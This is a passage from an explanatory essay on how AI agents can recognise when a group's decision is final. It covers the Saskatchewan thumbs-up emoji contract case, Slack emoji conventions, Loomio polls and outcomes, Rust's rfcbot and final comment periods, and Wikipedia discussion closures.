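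Achter's crop failed, and he delivered no flax. By the end of November the market price had risen to $41 a bushel. The company sued his farm for the difference between the market price and the contract price per tonne, which over 87 tonnes came to:

87 × ($1,614.09 − $669.26) = $82,200.21

Achter said the emoji meant only that he had received the contract. He hadn't had time to review it, and he expected a complete copy by fax or email to sign. Mickleborough hadn't photographed the back page, which held 14 general terms. Achter also said he would never have promised a crop he had yet to grow without a clause releasing him if it failed.

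The judge asked what a reasonable bystander who knew the background would have understood, not what Achter privately meant. Achter and Mickleborough had made 15 to 20 contracts, four of them by text message. The judgment describes three in which Mickleborough sent a photograph of a wheat contract and asked Achter to confirm its terms. Achter replied "Looks good", "Ok" and "Yup", and delivered the wheat each time. The judge concluded that the thumbs-up was another approval of the same kind. Saskatchewan law required a signature for the contract to be enforceable, and the judge held that the thumbs-up counted as one because it came from Achter's own phone and conveyed his acceptance.

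In *Achter Land & Cattle Ltd. v South West Terminal Ltd* (2024), the Court of Appeal for Saskatchewan dismissed the farm's appeal by two votes to one. All three judges agreed that the two sides had made a contract and disagreed only about the signature. The dissenting judge, Brian Barrington-Foote, found too little basis to conclude that the emoji showed an intention to be bound, even if the parties had agreed on the terms. The Supreme Court of Canada dismissed the farm's application to appeal on 24 July 2025, more than four years after the text message (*Achter Land & Cattle Ltd. v. South West Terminal Ltd*, 2025).

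The majority said the first judge would have been wrong to assume that a thumbs-up always means agreement, as quoted in law professor Eric Goldman's *Thumbs-Up Emoji Formed Binding Sales Contract in Canada*. They left open whether the emoji would have been a signature if the two men had had no such history. Goldman thinks that without that history, the court might have been less confident that the emoji meant agreement at all. He finds the dissent odd because the two men had already settled on making contracts by short text.

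The earlier replies came closest in the case to a convention about what a short answer meant. An agent with access to them would have had good grounds for reading the thumbs-up as a yes, but much weaker grounds if it had only that day's messages. Even the full history left room for dispute. Achter pointed out that most of his earlier deliveries were of grain he had already grown, while the flax hadn't been planted yet. A similar doubt could arise in Marta's company if colleagues had often used a thumbs-up to approve lunch orders and then used one under a venue contract. A reaction settles a question only if the group has agreed that it does, and it is safer to put that agreement in writing than to leave an agent to infer it from past habits.

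An agent also needs a slightly different test from the court's. A court has to decide who bears a loss after a dispute, so it has reason to hold people to how their words appeared. An agent working for Marta's company gains nothing by showing that a reasonable bystander would also have misread Dev, and it can ask him if it has any doubt about an expensive booking.

### Choosing what the emoji means

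Marta's company could adopt one of three conventions.

| Convention | Effort for each decision | What can remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Any thumbs-up counts | None beyond what people already do | Whether the person agreed or had only seen the message, and whether they could decide |
| A reserved emoji counts from anyone | A few seconds | Whether the person was entitled to close the discussion |
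| A reserved emoji counts only from a named owner | A few seconds, plus any wait for the owner | Whether the owner added it by mistake, or someone else used the owner's account |

A thumbs-up reaction is a poor way to mark a decision as final if the decision will cost money. People already use the thumbs-up for too many other purposes, and they would have to stop using it casually in that channel. Reserving another emoji for final decisions takes almost no effort and solves most of this problem, provided people don't also use it for jokes. But someone without the authority to close a discussion could still use the emoji to close it.

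Requiring the owner's emoji prevents that, but the agent will wait more often because the owner is busy or forgets. Suppose that when anyone can add the flag, people forget 10% of the time and the agent acts wrongly on 4% of decisions. If only Marta's flag counts, suppose the figures are 20% and 2%. If each forgotten flag wastes 30 minutes, as before, the restriction adds 0.10 × 30 = 3 minutes of waiting per decision. It saves 0.02 × L, where L is the time lost to one wrong action, so it is worthwhile when L exceeds 150 minutes. These figures are invented, but they suggest letting anyone flag low-stakes decisions and requiring the owner's flag for deposits and invitations. Naming a deputy for when Marta is away would lower the threshold.

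For decisions that need everyone's consent, the company would do better with a formal poll. An owner's emoji is also weaker evidence that she approved if an agent can act through her account, because Slack would attribute the agent's reaction to her.

The company could pin a rule like this to the channel: "A chequered flag from Marta means we have adopted the exact text of that message. The agent may act on it after one hour. An edit cancels the flag. If Marta removes the flag, the question is open again." Marta could then use a thumbs-up to show that she had read something without committing anyone. If she removes the flag after the invitations have gone out, the agent can't undo them, so it should stop any remaining steps and tell her what it has already sent.

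## Votes and stated outcomes in Loomio

A formal poll gives an agent more information than an emoji does, because it has a written question, a list of voters, a deadline and a count. Loomio is a web-based tool in which cooperatives, boards and community groups discuss and vote on questions. Closing a Loomio poll only ends the voting. The outcome is a separate statement that someone writes afterwards to say what the group decided. An agent that mistakes a closed poll for a decision could act too early, even if it has counted every vote correctly.

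### From discussion to outcome

Suppose a bakery cooperative has twelve members and an AI agent that places its orders. Ines, one of the members, wants to change flour suppliers. Loomio's *Proposals and polls* describes the stages her idea would go through:

1. Ines starts a discussion, where members ask about prices and deliveries.
2. She adds a proposal: "Buy our flour from Hartwell Mill from 1 June, for up to €900 a month." She sets a closing time and chooses who can vote.
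3. Members vote. They can give reasons, and they can change their votes until the poll closes. By default, Loomio reminds anyone who hasn't voted a day before the deadline.
4. The poll closes at the deadline, unless a thread admin (someone with the right to manage the discussion) closes it early or extends it.
5. Loomio asks the thread admins for an outcome, which then appears above the results. They can email it to members and set a date for reviewing the decision.

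Ordinary members can usually start a proposal. Social.Coop's *When and how to use Threads, Polls, and Proposals*, a guide for members of an online cooperative, encourages them to shape its policies by doing so. But the cooperative's bylaws require any policy change to go to the full group before anyone implements it. If the bakery had the same rule for suppliers and Ines invited only the four people who bake, even a unanimous vote would not authorize a change to the order.

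The list of voters can also change during the vote. When an admin removes someone from the group, Loomio deletes that person's votes from open polls. Thread admins can remove a single voter, or introduce vote weights after voting has begun and set one person's weight to zero. An admin could use any of these powers to cancel a vote they dislike. Loomio shows the weights next to the votes, so members can at least see when someone's weight is zero. Anonymous polls don't allow weights or the removal of individual voters.

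Ines could also change the price during voting, and early voters would then have agreed to a different text. Loomio doesn't allow edits to a poll after it closes, so a closed poll gives the agent a more stable text than an approved Slack message does.

A longer vote gives more members time to take part but keeps the agent waiting. Social.Coop suggests allowing more than the default three days, because many of its members check in once a week or less. A thread admin might close a poll early while their side is ahead, or extend it until more supporters have voted. Hiding the results until the poll closes makes this harder, and nobody can reopen a poll with hidden results. A thread admin can reopen most other polls. Loomio records the reopening in the thread but no longer notifies voters automatically.

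How a group decides depends on the process it has chosen. According to Loomio's *Outcome*, a group using consent has decided when no objections remain, and a group using consensus has decided when the majority required by its own rules agrees. In the advice process, one person decides after considering what others say. An outcome can record a refusal, or a choice that the votes didn't determine. In one of Loomio's sample outcomes, a proposal fails because of its budget and two people agree to write a new one. In another, a project manager extends a timeline by ten days and describes the decision as "my call to make".

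### What a block does

Loomio's consensus template offers four votes, which Loomio's *Consensus process* defines as follows:

- Agree: the voter supports the proposal.
- Abstain: the decision doesn't affect the voter, who will accept whatever the group decides.
- Disagree: something has to change before the voter can support the proposal.
- Block: the voter has a fundamental disagreement that the group cannot resolve.

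Loomio warns that people can misuse blocks, and advises groups to remove the option if they don't want it. The template requires anyone who blocks to give a reason.

Groups can also rename the options and write their own explanations, as Loomio's *Custom poll templates release* (2022) describes. "Agree" might mean "I want this" in one group and "I can live with this" in another, so an agent should read the explanation that voters see below the option's name. Votes can be hard to interpret when a proposal combines two requests. If Ines asked about flour and a new oven in one proposal, a member who wanted only the flour would have no accurate way to vote.

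Users have long disagreed about whether one block should stop a proposal. A community member, altruism (2012), put the question to a vote in *Should we allow proposals to be blocked?* Another member, tortoise, argued that a block was an invitation to more discussion and that people could ignore it. Strype (2013) noted in *Using a 'Block'* that the software treated a block as just a stronger "no".

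Groups can now set how many blocks it takes to stop a proposal. Loomio's *Vote share requirements* explains how to set a minimum or maximum percentage for each option. If the bakery sets Block to "no more than 0%", one block stops the proposal. When Loomio's Robert Guthrie asked users about their own rules in *Feature feedback request*, one user described allowing at most 1% of voters to register a "concern". In a group of fewer than 100 voters, one person is more than 1%, so that rule gives everyone a veto.

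A group can also set a quorum, the share of eligible voters who must take part for the result to be valid. Loomio introduced quorums in September 2025, and its *Poll quorum* (2025) describes them as useful for boards and committees. Meeting a quorum doesn't mean the group has agreed. In an example in Loomio's *Quorum*, a five-member board needs 60% participation for a consent proposal. Two members consent and one objects, which meets the quorum, so the organiser may close the vote early. The poll will then be valid and closed, but the objection will remain, so under the consent process the board won't yet have agreed.

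### Seven agree, two abstain and one blocks

Ten of the bakery's twelve members vote on the flour proposal. Seven agree, two abstain and one blocks. Whether the proposal passes depends on the cooperative's rule. Under one rule in the table, which a group considered in *Bylaws revision*, a proposal that someone blocked would need at least nine times as many Agree votes as Disagree and Block votes combined.

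| Possible rule | Calculation | Does the proposal pass? |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of votes cast agree | 7/10 = 70% | Yes |
| At least 75% of votes cast agree | 7/10 = 70% | No |
| At least 75% agree, ignoring abstentions | 7/8 = 87.5% | Yes |
| At least 60% of eligible voters agree | 7/12 = 58% | No |
| Nobody blocks | 1 block | No |
| Nine times as many agree as disagree or block | 7 to 1 | No |
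| Ines decides after taking advice | Votes are advisory | Ines chooses |

Loomio counts abstentions as votes cast, so a group that ignores them would have to work out the percentage itself.

If the poll has closed and nobody has published an outcome, the agent should report that seven members agreed, two abstained and one blocked, and that it can find no recorded decision. It shouldn't order from Hartwell Mill. It also shouldn't tell the mill that the cooperative has said no, since the members may be working out a change that satisfies the person who blocked. It can help by asking the thread admins to publish an outcome, perhaps offering a draft that leaves the decision blank.

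The cooperative could avoid this wait by agreeing in advance that a proposal takes effect if it meets every requirement when the poll closes. This rule would make the decision final, so the agent could act on the result. Loomio shows whether a proposal has met each requirement, but the agent should save that result when the poll closes because it may change later. When Loomio changed how it applies vote weights to quorums and thresholds, the change also applied to closed polls, so a proposal that met its quorum when members voted might now appear to have missed it.

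A sample thread in Loomio's *Using threads* has an outcome that an agent couldn't have inferred from the votes. Jamie proposes a six-week trial of returnable bottles in three cafes. Samira agrees, Alex abstains and Jamie doesn't vote. Only a third of the eligible voters have agreed, but Jamie's published outcome is to run the trial.

Jamie's outcome also changes the plan. Under the proposal, the group would review transport costs at the end of the trial, but Jamie wrote in the outcome that they should do so every week. An agent that saw the proposal had passed and followed its original text would schedule the review at the wrong time. Alex had said he could support the trial once someone confirmed the collection dates with each cafe. The outcome doesn't mention this condition, so an agent should probably ask about it before arranging collections.

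### Participation and the effort of writing an outcome

There seem to be no independent figures on how many Loomio polls close without an outcome, or on how many eligible people usually vote. Loomio says that many discussions end naturally without a proposal or a published outcome and are still useful. They may be useful to the people involved, but an agent that reads one later will have to guess what the group decided. Participation can also be very low. In the 2012 vote about blocks, only five of 100 eligible people voted, with four in favour and one abstaining, so the 80% agreement among voters came from 4% of the group.

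The members would vote on an important supplier anyway, so helping the agent adds only the time it takes to write an outcome. In an invented example, writing one takes three minutes, and admins forget one time in five, losing 30 minutes each time. The average time is then 3 + 0.2 × 30 = 9 minutes per decision. If waiting for outcomes cuts the agent's wrong actions from 5% to 2%, an outcome is worth writing when one wrong action would waste more than 9/0.03 = 300 minutes, which a mistaken flour contract could easily do.

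### What an agent can see and change

Loomio gave agents read access in July 2026. Its *Agent API and Copy Markdown* (2026) describes how an agent can use a member's key to read the threads that member can see. People can also copy a whole thread as structured text, with votes and outcomes labelled separately, and paste it into an AI assistant.

Loomio initially also offered a "facilitator skill", a set of instructions that helped an assistant identify agreement, objections and low participation, and required it to ask for confirmation before recording an outcome. Guthrie (2026) announced in *Copy for AI button* on 27 July that people could copy the skill along with a thread. Four days later, after feedback, he said Loomio had removed it for now.

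The programming interface gives an agent enough information to distinguish a closed poll from a stated outcome, but it's easy to misuse. Loomio tells developers they can list "decided proposals" by requesting closed polls. That list can include rejected proposals and polls with no outcome. In *Adding a b1 API endpoint for getting Poll by key*, the developer miriam (2021) described software that waited for a poll to close and then retrieved the votes. This makes sense for collecting votes, but an ordering agent built the same way could buy flour that the members had voted against.

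Loomio can notify other software when a poll reaches its deadline, when a person closes or reopens it, and when someone publishes or updates an outcome. These notifications carry no signature, so anyone who learns the receiving address could send a false one. They may also arrive twice or in the wrong order. The bakery's agent could handle this as follows:

1. When it receives notice of an outcome, it retrieves the current poll and outcome from Loomio.
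2. It confirms that the poll is closed, and doesn't rely on the deadline alone. Giuseppe, in *Poll does not close after that expiration time ends*, reported a poll on his own installation that stayed open past its deadline and never offered him an outcome button.
3. It checks that the author of the outcome was entitled to state the decision, and that the text actually adopts the proposal.
4. It follows the outcome where the outcome differs from the proposal, and asks if the difference is large.
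5. If someone reopens the poll or updates the outcome, it stops any steps it hasn't yet taken and checks again.

In the third step, the agent still has to interpret ordinary language. The cooperative could make this easier by starting every outcome with "Adopted" or "Not adopted". It could use Loomio's tags instead, but anyone who can edit the discussion's introduction can tag an outcome, including people who aren't allowed to write outcomes.

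The documented interface has no command for voting or publishing an outcome, so an agent that uses only this interface can't set its own closure marker. With enough rights, it can still influence the vote by editing an open proposal or moving its deadline. With a group admin's key, it could even remove members, which would delete their votes from open polls. Loomio also treats every action as coming from the key's owner. The bakery should therefore give its agent a separate account without admin rights.

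## The bot that records team decisions in the Rust project

The developers of the Rust programming language work mostly in public, in discussion threads on GitHub, a site for sharing and reviewing code. Small teams decide what to change. For their more important decisions, they use rfcbot, a program that reads typed commands in a thread, lists who has approved, and times the final period for objections. An enthusiastic comment doesn't count as approval, so an agent has much less to interpret than it would in a Slack channel.

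The document under discussion is often a request for comments (RFC), a written proposal for a major change. Its author submits it as a pull request, a proposed change to a project's files that others can review and merge. Teams also use the bot before stabilization, when they add a feature to the standard release and promise to keep supporting it.

### From a command to a final comment period

The Rust Project's guide to the bot and the Rust lang team's *FCP decisions*, the rules of the team that designs the language, describe these steps:

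1. A team member or adviser writes `@rfcbot fcp merge` to propose accepting the document. Writing `close` instead of `merge` proposes rejecting it, and `postpone` proposes putting it off.
2. The bot posts a comment with a checkbox for each member of the teams whose labels are on the thread, such as `T-lang` for the language team.
3. Members approve by ticking their boxes or writing `@rfcbot reviewed`.
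4. A member or adviser who objects writes `@rfcbot concern` and a short name for the objection. This is a blocking concern, and the team can't finish until someone resolves it. The person who raised it can do so with `@rfcbot resolve` and the same name.
5. When enough members have approved and no concerns are open, the final comment period (FCP) begins. This is the last chance for anyone, inside or outside the team, to object.
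6. If the period ends without a new concern, the decision is final, and the bot posts a comment to say that the time is up.

The final comment period lasts ten calendar days, so that it always includes at least five working days. The Rust Project advertises it in places such as the newsletter *This Week in Rust*. If someone raises a new concern during those ten days, the proposal returns to the previous stage.

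The bot announces the comment period only after all but two of the team's members have approved, according to a participant in the forum thread *Fortifying the process against feature bloat*. Even the people who run the process can forget this threshold. In the Rust lang team's *Lang-team champions and initiatives v3.0* (2025), a proposal with the minutes of the meeting that discussed it, Niko Matsakis gave the threshold as two thirds, then added that he thought this was wrong. Both rules require the same number of approvals in a team of six, seven or eight, but in a team of 30, two thirds is 20 and all but two is 28. An agent should wait for the bot's announcement instead of counting approvals itself.

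Software can also track a proposal by its labels. *Rust Versions*, an index of changes to Rust on releases.rs, lists several of these labels with their official descriptions.

| Stage | What starts it | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Members are signing off | `@rfcbot fcp merge` | `proposed-final-comment-period`, `disposition-merge` |
| Last objections | Enough approvals and no open concerns | `final-comment-period`, `disposition-merge`, sometimes `S-waiting-on-fcp` |
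| Accepted RFC awaiting implementation | Someone opens an issue to track the work | `B-rfc-approved`, `C-tracking-issue` |

An agent needs to check a proposal's disposition as well as its stage, because a proposal to reject an idea goes through the same checkboxes and ten-day comment period as a proposal to accept it. An agent that looked only for a completed comment period could start building a feature the team had just turned down.

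A comment can contain other text as long as each command starts on its own line. The bot also accepts a few variations, such as "merging" for "merge". This is convenient for people, but an agent that posts through a member's account should not put an example command on its own line, because the bot might carry it out.

Instructions for the bot can also go out of date. One copy of its guide, with a list of team labels dated September 2016, gives the comment period as one week. An agent that calculated the deadline from that copy would act three days early. According to the Rust Project's *rfcbot*, the infrastructure team has lost access to the bot's original account. The bot now posts as `rust-rfcbot`, but people must still address commands to `@rfcbot`. An agent that trusted only the old account would miss every new announcement and could be misled by anyone who gained control of that account.

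A member can stop the process with `@rfcbot fcp cancel`. This deletes the bot's record of the proposal, including any concerns, but leaves the comments in the thread. If somebody proposes the same thing again, an agent that relies on the bot's records will miss the earlier objections.

The bot's record doesn't establish exactly which text the team approved. In the forum thread *How can we solve the problem of unmerged RFCs after their FCP?*, one participant explains that a team sometimes completes the comment period before the author has made a few changes the team asked for. Those requests are written in ordinary prose, so an agent has to read the RFC's discussion to find them, and it should compare the final file with what members asked for.

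### Reversing a decision

Under the language team's rules, only another FCP can reverse a decision made by FCP. The team also expects a reason to revisit the decision, which can be new experience, new information or a reasoned change of mind. Anyone proposing a reversal should explain which parts of the original reasoning no longer apply.

"A reasoned change of mind" is a loose condition, since nothing outside the team has to have changed. The procedure is stricter, because someone entitled to start an FCP has to propose the reversal and nearly all the members have to approve it. An agent therefore has a fairly clear way to tell a complaint from a reopening. A user's complaint that the team chose the wrong syntax leaves the decision in place, however well argued. If a member starts an FCP to change the syntax, the team is reconsidering, but the old decision stands until the new one is final.

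But the code may change before the team decides again. The Rust lang team's minutes describe a change to how the compiler, the program that turns Rust code into software, evaluates some code in advance. After the team approved it, a contributor, theemathas, found a case that exposed a problem. Another contributor, Ralf, reverted the stabilization, fixed the problem and proposed the change again, and a team member started a new FCP. An agent that looked only for a later FCP could have kept treating the feature as stable after Ralf had reverted it.

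The Rust lang team's *Decision making* describes "champion decisions", which one member or adviser can make alone, for example to start an experiment. Others can raise concerns but can't block the decision, though any member can ask to turn it into an FCP. A champion decision represents only the champion's view, so an agent that reads that the team has begun an experiment with a feature shouldn't tell users that Rust has agreed to adopt it.

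### When one member objects

For years the language team had no clear way to proceed when all but one of its members agreed. Its original rules called for consensus and let the team's leader decide if the members couldn't reach it. Matsakis wrote in 2025 that, in practice, the team generally treated a blocking concern as something it couldn't override, but sometimes put substantial pressure on the person who raised it to withdraw it. He told the meeting that he had occasionally pressured people privately to give way.

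The team discussed a replacement on 12 March 2025. Matsakis suggested that once a proposal had enough approvals, a member with an unresolved concern should write it up and present it at a meeting. If the proposal's owner then made no change that satisfied the member, the concern would stand only if at least a third of the full members, and no fewer than two people, supported it. He thought seeking complete consensus led people to weaken their proposals early to avoid controversy, and gave more influence to those willing to upset others.

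Josh Triplett, another member, objected to using this rule for stabilization, which the team can't easily undo. He argued that in a team of five or six people with different expertise, only one person may understand a particular problem. He wanted to try the rule on reversible decisions first. Another member, TC, said that if four colleagues told him a proposal was fine, he would trust them even if he still had doubts, and call that consensus. He wanted the same standard at both stages, so that an RFC's author would have a clear path to stabilization. Matsakis considered a process incomplete if a large majority couldn't use it to reach a decision. The meeting ended without agreement on this point.

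The team revised its rules in April 2026, about thirteen months later. One member or adviser can still block a proposal without anyone's support. The difference comes when the objector won't withdraw the concern:

1. Someone, such as the document's author, writes a resolution. It summarises the concern well enough for the objector to recognise it, lists any changes to the proposal and explains the reasoning.
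2. The team holds a separate FCP on the resolution.
3. A full member can block the resolution, but another full member has to second that objection. Advisers can't block at this stage.
4. If nobody seconds it within a reasonable time, the member has to withdraw it. Before doing so, they can ask for a meeting, write a document explaining why the resolution is wrong and ask again for a second.
5. If the resolution changed the proposal, the original FCP starts again. Otherwise it continues.

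A member can second an objection without agreeing with it if they think the team has moved too fast. Under the rules, members should also be careful about refusing to second an objection when a more cautious option would leave the choice open. These provisions partly address Triplett's worry, but a lone expert still has to persuade one colleague. They also slow down contested decisions. If a resolution changes the proposal, the team goes through two ten-day periods, one for the resolution and one for the revised text, plus the time members take to sign off.

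The Rust lang team's *PR #360 Rationale* explains that the revision was meant to give individuals more autonomy and help the people driving a feature make progress. The principle "Perfection is a process", which accepts that the team will learn some things only after people use a feature, conflicted with another principle, "Treasure dissent". The team put the first ahead of the second on this question, so it would take at least two members to block the rest. Triplett disagreed and asked to record a dissent. The page has a heading for it and a note that he will add the text later.

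A 2021 proposal for the team's principles ranked "Treasure dissent" first of six in priority, and the current rules rank it last of five. The lists differ in other ways, but the team seems to have become less willing to let one person hold up a decision.

Under the new rules, the bot also has less of the information an agent needs. The language team asks in meetings whether anyone seconds an objection, so the list of concerns in the thread doesn't show which objections have been seconded. According to the guide, only the person who raised a concern can mark it resolved. If this is still true, a member who has lost the argument has to enter the command that removes their own objection, or the team has to cancel the FCP and start again. Until then, an agent following the bot would correctly report that the proposal was blocked, even if everyone at the meeting thought the matter was settled.

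### How five teams adopted a policy on language models

A decision in 2026 required a much larger group to agree. Jynn Nelson had written a policy on how contributors could use large language models (LLMs) in `rust-lang/rust`, the project's main code repository. The pull request for the policy dates from 17 April, according to *Rust's Draft LLM Policy Draws the Right Line* (Crosley, 2026). A month later it was still open, with 65 comments on the thread and another 284 on the text. On 5 August, Nelson announced in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (2026) that five teams had recently adopted the policy.

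The decision therefore took between 30 and 110 days. Nelson doesn't say how much of that time was spent on sign-offs, but refers to "nightmare" requirements for 30 people to approve. A ten-day comment period would have been a small part of the total unless the policy passed soon after Crosley wrote about it. Rust has no single leader who could have chosen a policy. Nelson thinks even a policy that everyone somewhat dislikes is better than unpublished rules that moderators apply inconsistently.

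The Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy* applies to the compiler, libraries, types, rustdoc and bootstrap teams and their subteams, because those teams ratified it. The language team didn't, so its proposals and stabilization reports are exempt even when they are in the same repository. An agent preparing a comment there would need to check the team label as well as the policy. Pull requests written before the policy took effect are exempt from one of the policy's restrictions, a ban on using LLMs for changes that could undermine Rust's safety guarantees.

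Nelson made the policy easier to change than to adopt. A typo fix needs only ordinary approval. A new rule needs two approvals and no concerns from each of the five teams. That comes to ten approvals if nobody approves for more than one team. The teams can abolish the whole policy through another FCP, and the Leadership Council, which represents Rust's teams, can abolish it if someone presents evidence of active harm. If the project creates a committee on LLMs, any policy the committee sets will take precedence.

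People kept arguing after the decision. In *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, a forum thread opened for that purpose, a contributor with more than 100 pull requests called the new treatment of LLM-assisted work patronizing and urged the community to change it. Someone replied that the project would run experiments and survey maintainers before refining the policy. The contributor had raised a serious objection from long experience but hadn't used any of the routes for changing the policy, so an agent should keep applying it and could point the contributor to those routes.

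The policy also bars the five teams from treating an LLM's review as sufficient grounds to merge or reject a change, and an LLM's comment can't block a change unless a human reviewer endorses it. It bans replacing human judgement with an LLM's, which would presumably rule out an agent typing `@rfcbot reviewed` on a member's behalf. Agents in these teams can therefore read closure markers but shouldn't set them.

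### Missed notices and unmerged proposals

The rule that a proposal can proceed without sign-off from two of the members is a compromise. If a team requires every member to sign off, one person who is away or overloaded can delay a decision indefinitely, and somebody has to chase them. If it doesn't, a decision may become final before that person notices it.

Both problems come up in *PSA*, a forum thread about a change that let proposals advance without every sign-off. One team member feared that nobody would have a reason to track them down anymore. Later in the thread, a participant reported that an RFC had been merged that morning before they could raise concerns about it. About 80 GitHub issues mentioning them changed every day, and on most days they didn't even scan the list. One notice from a bot is easy to miss among the 800 or so updates that would arrive over a ten-day comment period.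 The person who had merged the RFC apologised and suggested dealing with the concerns at stabilization.

Another participant recommended an email filter for messages from `rfcbot` and a web page that lists open decisions. The filter would presumably miss messages from the bot's new account. The compiler team has since given its FCPs to a dedicated group of reviewers, so it has fewer people to chase. An agent could also send each member a short list of the decisions about to close, without taking part in them.

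After the comment period, a person still has to merge an accepted RFC. The Rust Project's *RFC Merge Procedure* says almost anyone can do this by opening a tracking issue, adding labels, renaming the file, adding links and posting a final comment. These steps take a few minutes, but participants in the thread about unmerged RFCs found that nobody was responsible for doing them. One RFC, for a small library function, had been waiting about ten months. A contributor said they got their own RFCs merged by repeatedly contacting members of the team that had approved them.

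One participant suggested letting the bot merge everything automatically. Another looked at one of the other delayed RFCs and found concerns and questions that still seemed unresolved. An unmerged proposal may have been forgotten or may need more work, and the delay alone doesn't show which. An agent could prepare the tracking issue and the renamed file, list any changes that members had asked for, and leave the checking and merging to a person.

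The Rust Project's *Program management update* (2026), published on 14 July, covers proposals at different stages of approval. A proposal for a team to improve the documentation of Rust's processes had finished its final comment period and was expected to merge, after which the project would create the team. The committee on LLMs was still under discussion. The council had accepted a plan to hold the next all-hands meeting in 2027. An agent summarising this page should say that the project had approved the documentation team but not yet set it up, and that it had not approved the committee.

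No one appears to have published typical times from proposal to decision, and individual cases vary widely. A request to stabilize a library function, `is_unique`, reached its comment period within 22 days of being opened, according to the releases.rs index. The policy on LLMs took at least a month and possibly more than three. The bot adds almost no work, since a member who has read a proposal can approve it in seconds. Most of the time is spent reading, arguing and waiting for the last few people, which a careful group would have to do even without a bot.

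### A proposal to count silence as consent

The Rust lang team's *Lang team tenets, decision making, advisors* (2021) proposed a faster procedure for decisions that the team could reverse. A member would write `@rustbot merge`, which would immediately start a ten-day waiting period. If nobody objected, the proposal would pass, even if no other member had responded. Stabilization, which is much harder to reverse, would still need an explicit response from everyone.

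Members would have had commands for more than approving or raising a concern. `hold` would stop the decision while they thought about it, and the bot would remind them every few days. `restart` would clear most of the responses and begin the ten days again, for example after a major rewrite. `dissent` would record that a member disagreed but was willing to let the others proceed. It would take two dissents to block a decision.

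The proposal also started the ten-day period earlier. rfcbot waits until enough members have approved, on the assumption that outsiders will comment after the team has made up its mind. In practice, according to the proposal, the last people to agree were usually team members. In one of its examples, a member places a hold and lifts it after eleven days, and the decision takes effect immediately. With rfcbot, the ten days would start only when the member lifted the hold, so the decision would take at least 21 days.

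This would have worked badly for someone who receives 80 updates a day. A member who didn't notice a proposal could lose the chance to object, although the team could reverse the decision later. The design also let one member set another's status, which was convenient after a meeting but meant that a recorded "merge" might not have come from the person named beside it. The design relied on members trusting one another, and the plan was to link each status to the comment that set it. An agent would have had to follow those links to find out who had approved.

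The language team documented the procedure but never built the tools for it. In March 2025, Matsakis wrote that the process had never truly been implemented. The team removed the instructions in the April 2026 revision, saying it might reconsider them. A reader who found them before then would have learned a procedure that the team didn't follow. For an agent, the commands that members use in recent threads are better evidence of the rules than a page describing them.

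Champion decisions keep part of the idea by letting one person proceed without waiting for approval. In the minutes of a Rust language-team meeting, Matsakis describes a similar approach for small changes. Someone nominates the change for discussion and can go ahead if nobody requests a final comment period (FCP). He adds that this doesn't amount to the consensus that an FCP represents.

The compiler team comes closest to treating silence as consent. Under the Rust Project's *Proposals, Approvals and Stabilization*, someone can submit a medium-sized change as a major change proposal. One other team member endorses it with `@rustbot second`, and the others have ten days to object with `@rustbot concern`. The team asks for this exact wording so that software can find the objections. The ten days start again once members resolve all the concerns. If there is a dispute, the team's leaders can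 settle it. The team can skip the wait for a change that is easy to reverse or unlikely to meet further objections.

The acceptance marker for major change proposals is easier to set wrongly than rfcbot's. According to the Rust Project's *Major Changes*, adding the label `major-change-accepted` to a proposal triggers its acceptance, and the bot then notifies the team's chat. Someone who can edit labels could add this one too early by mistake. Before starting work, an agent should check that a second member endorsed the proposal, that no concerns are open, and that ten days have passed or the team agreed to skip the wait. Even then, the agent may not have permission to merge the result, because accepting the proposal doesn't replace any approval the code needs later.

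## Wikipedia closures and the bots that carry them out

Rust's bot can wait for nearly everyone on a team to sign off because it has a list of the team's members. Wikipedia has no such list for most of its decisions, since anyone who notices a debate can join it. Instead, an editor who took no part in the debate reads it and records the outcome. Wikipedians call this closing the discussion. For some routine jobs, such as renaming a category, a bot then makes the edits.

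### Who may close a discussion

Editors who can't settle a dispute can start a request for comment (RfC), which puts a question to the wider community, unlike Rust's RFCs, which are documents. Zhang (2019) describes the process in *Systems for Collective Human Curation of Online Discussion*. An editor posts a neutrally worded question and adds a tag. A bot called Legobot then lists the question on public noticeboards and notifies some of the editors who have volunteered to comment. By default, the discussion runs for 30 days. If someone closes it formally, they put a coloured box around the thread, with a closing statement that summarises the arguments and gives the result.

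Most closers are experienced, but they don't have to be administrators (volunteers with extra powers, such as deleting pages) unless the result needs those powers. Unregistered users aren't allowed to close formal discussions. In 2018, one closed a debate about the flag of Syria that had run for more than a month. When an editor questioned the closure in Wikipedia's *Requests for comment/Archive 16* (2018), another editor undid it. An agent that looked only for the coloured box could have acted on the result in the meantime, so an agent also needs to check who closed the discussion.

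Wikipedia's non-admin closure page requires closers to be uninvolved. They should watch for conflicts of interest, including apparent ones, because these can make people doubt a genuine consensus. The rule suits a site with thousands of editors better than a small company. Everyone in Marta's channel has some interest in the launch date, so her company would have to bring in a closer from outside or accept one with a stake in it.

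According to the same page, closers of highly technical discussions should know enough about the subject to assess the arguments. This requirement can conflict with neutrality, since the people who know a subject best may already have taken sides.

Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, the quality of the arguments determines the result, not a simple majority. About half of RfCs include a section for votes, but several frequent closers told Zhang and her colleagues that they give less weight to votes without reasons or a basis in policy. Otherwise, people could win by recruiting friends or creating extra accounts.

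Closers have a lot of power because they weigh the arguments. Under Wikipedia's advice on closing discussions, they can judge whether editors reached consensus in a borderline case, for example, but not which outcome would be better. The discussion has to justify the result. Editors call a closure that imposes the closer's own preference a "supervote".

A closing statement can also record that a group decided only part of a question. *Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026), published in Wikipedia's community newspaper, *The Signpost*, describes several recent closures. The editor Mz7 closed a debate about when new accounts should gain extra rights, which had drawn 163 comments from 74 people. Mz7 found consensus for one change, which was to count time from a user's first edit instead of from the creation of the account. In another debate, Barkeep49 found consensus to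 put a weekly "article for improvement" on the main page, but no clear consensus on some details of how to do it. An agent that read only "consensus reached" might choose those details itself.

### From a category debate to a bot's edits

Categories group Wikipedia's pages by subject or status. Renaming one can mean editing every page in it, which is tedious for a person and easy for a bot. The procedure has four stages:

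1. An editor proposes a change, and others discuss it.
2. After seven days, an administrator, or sometimes another editor, decides whether there is a consensus. The closer can also relist the discussion to allow more time.
3. The closer carries out the result or makes sure that it goes on a working page, a list of jobs for the bot.
4. The bot reads the list and makes the edits.

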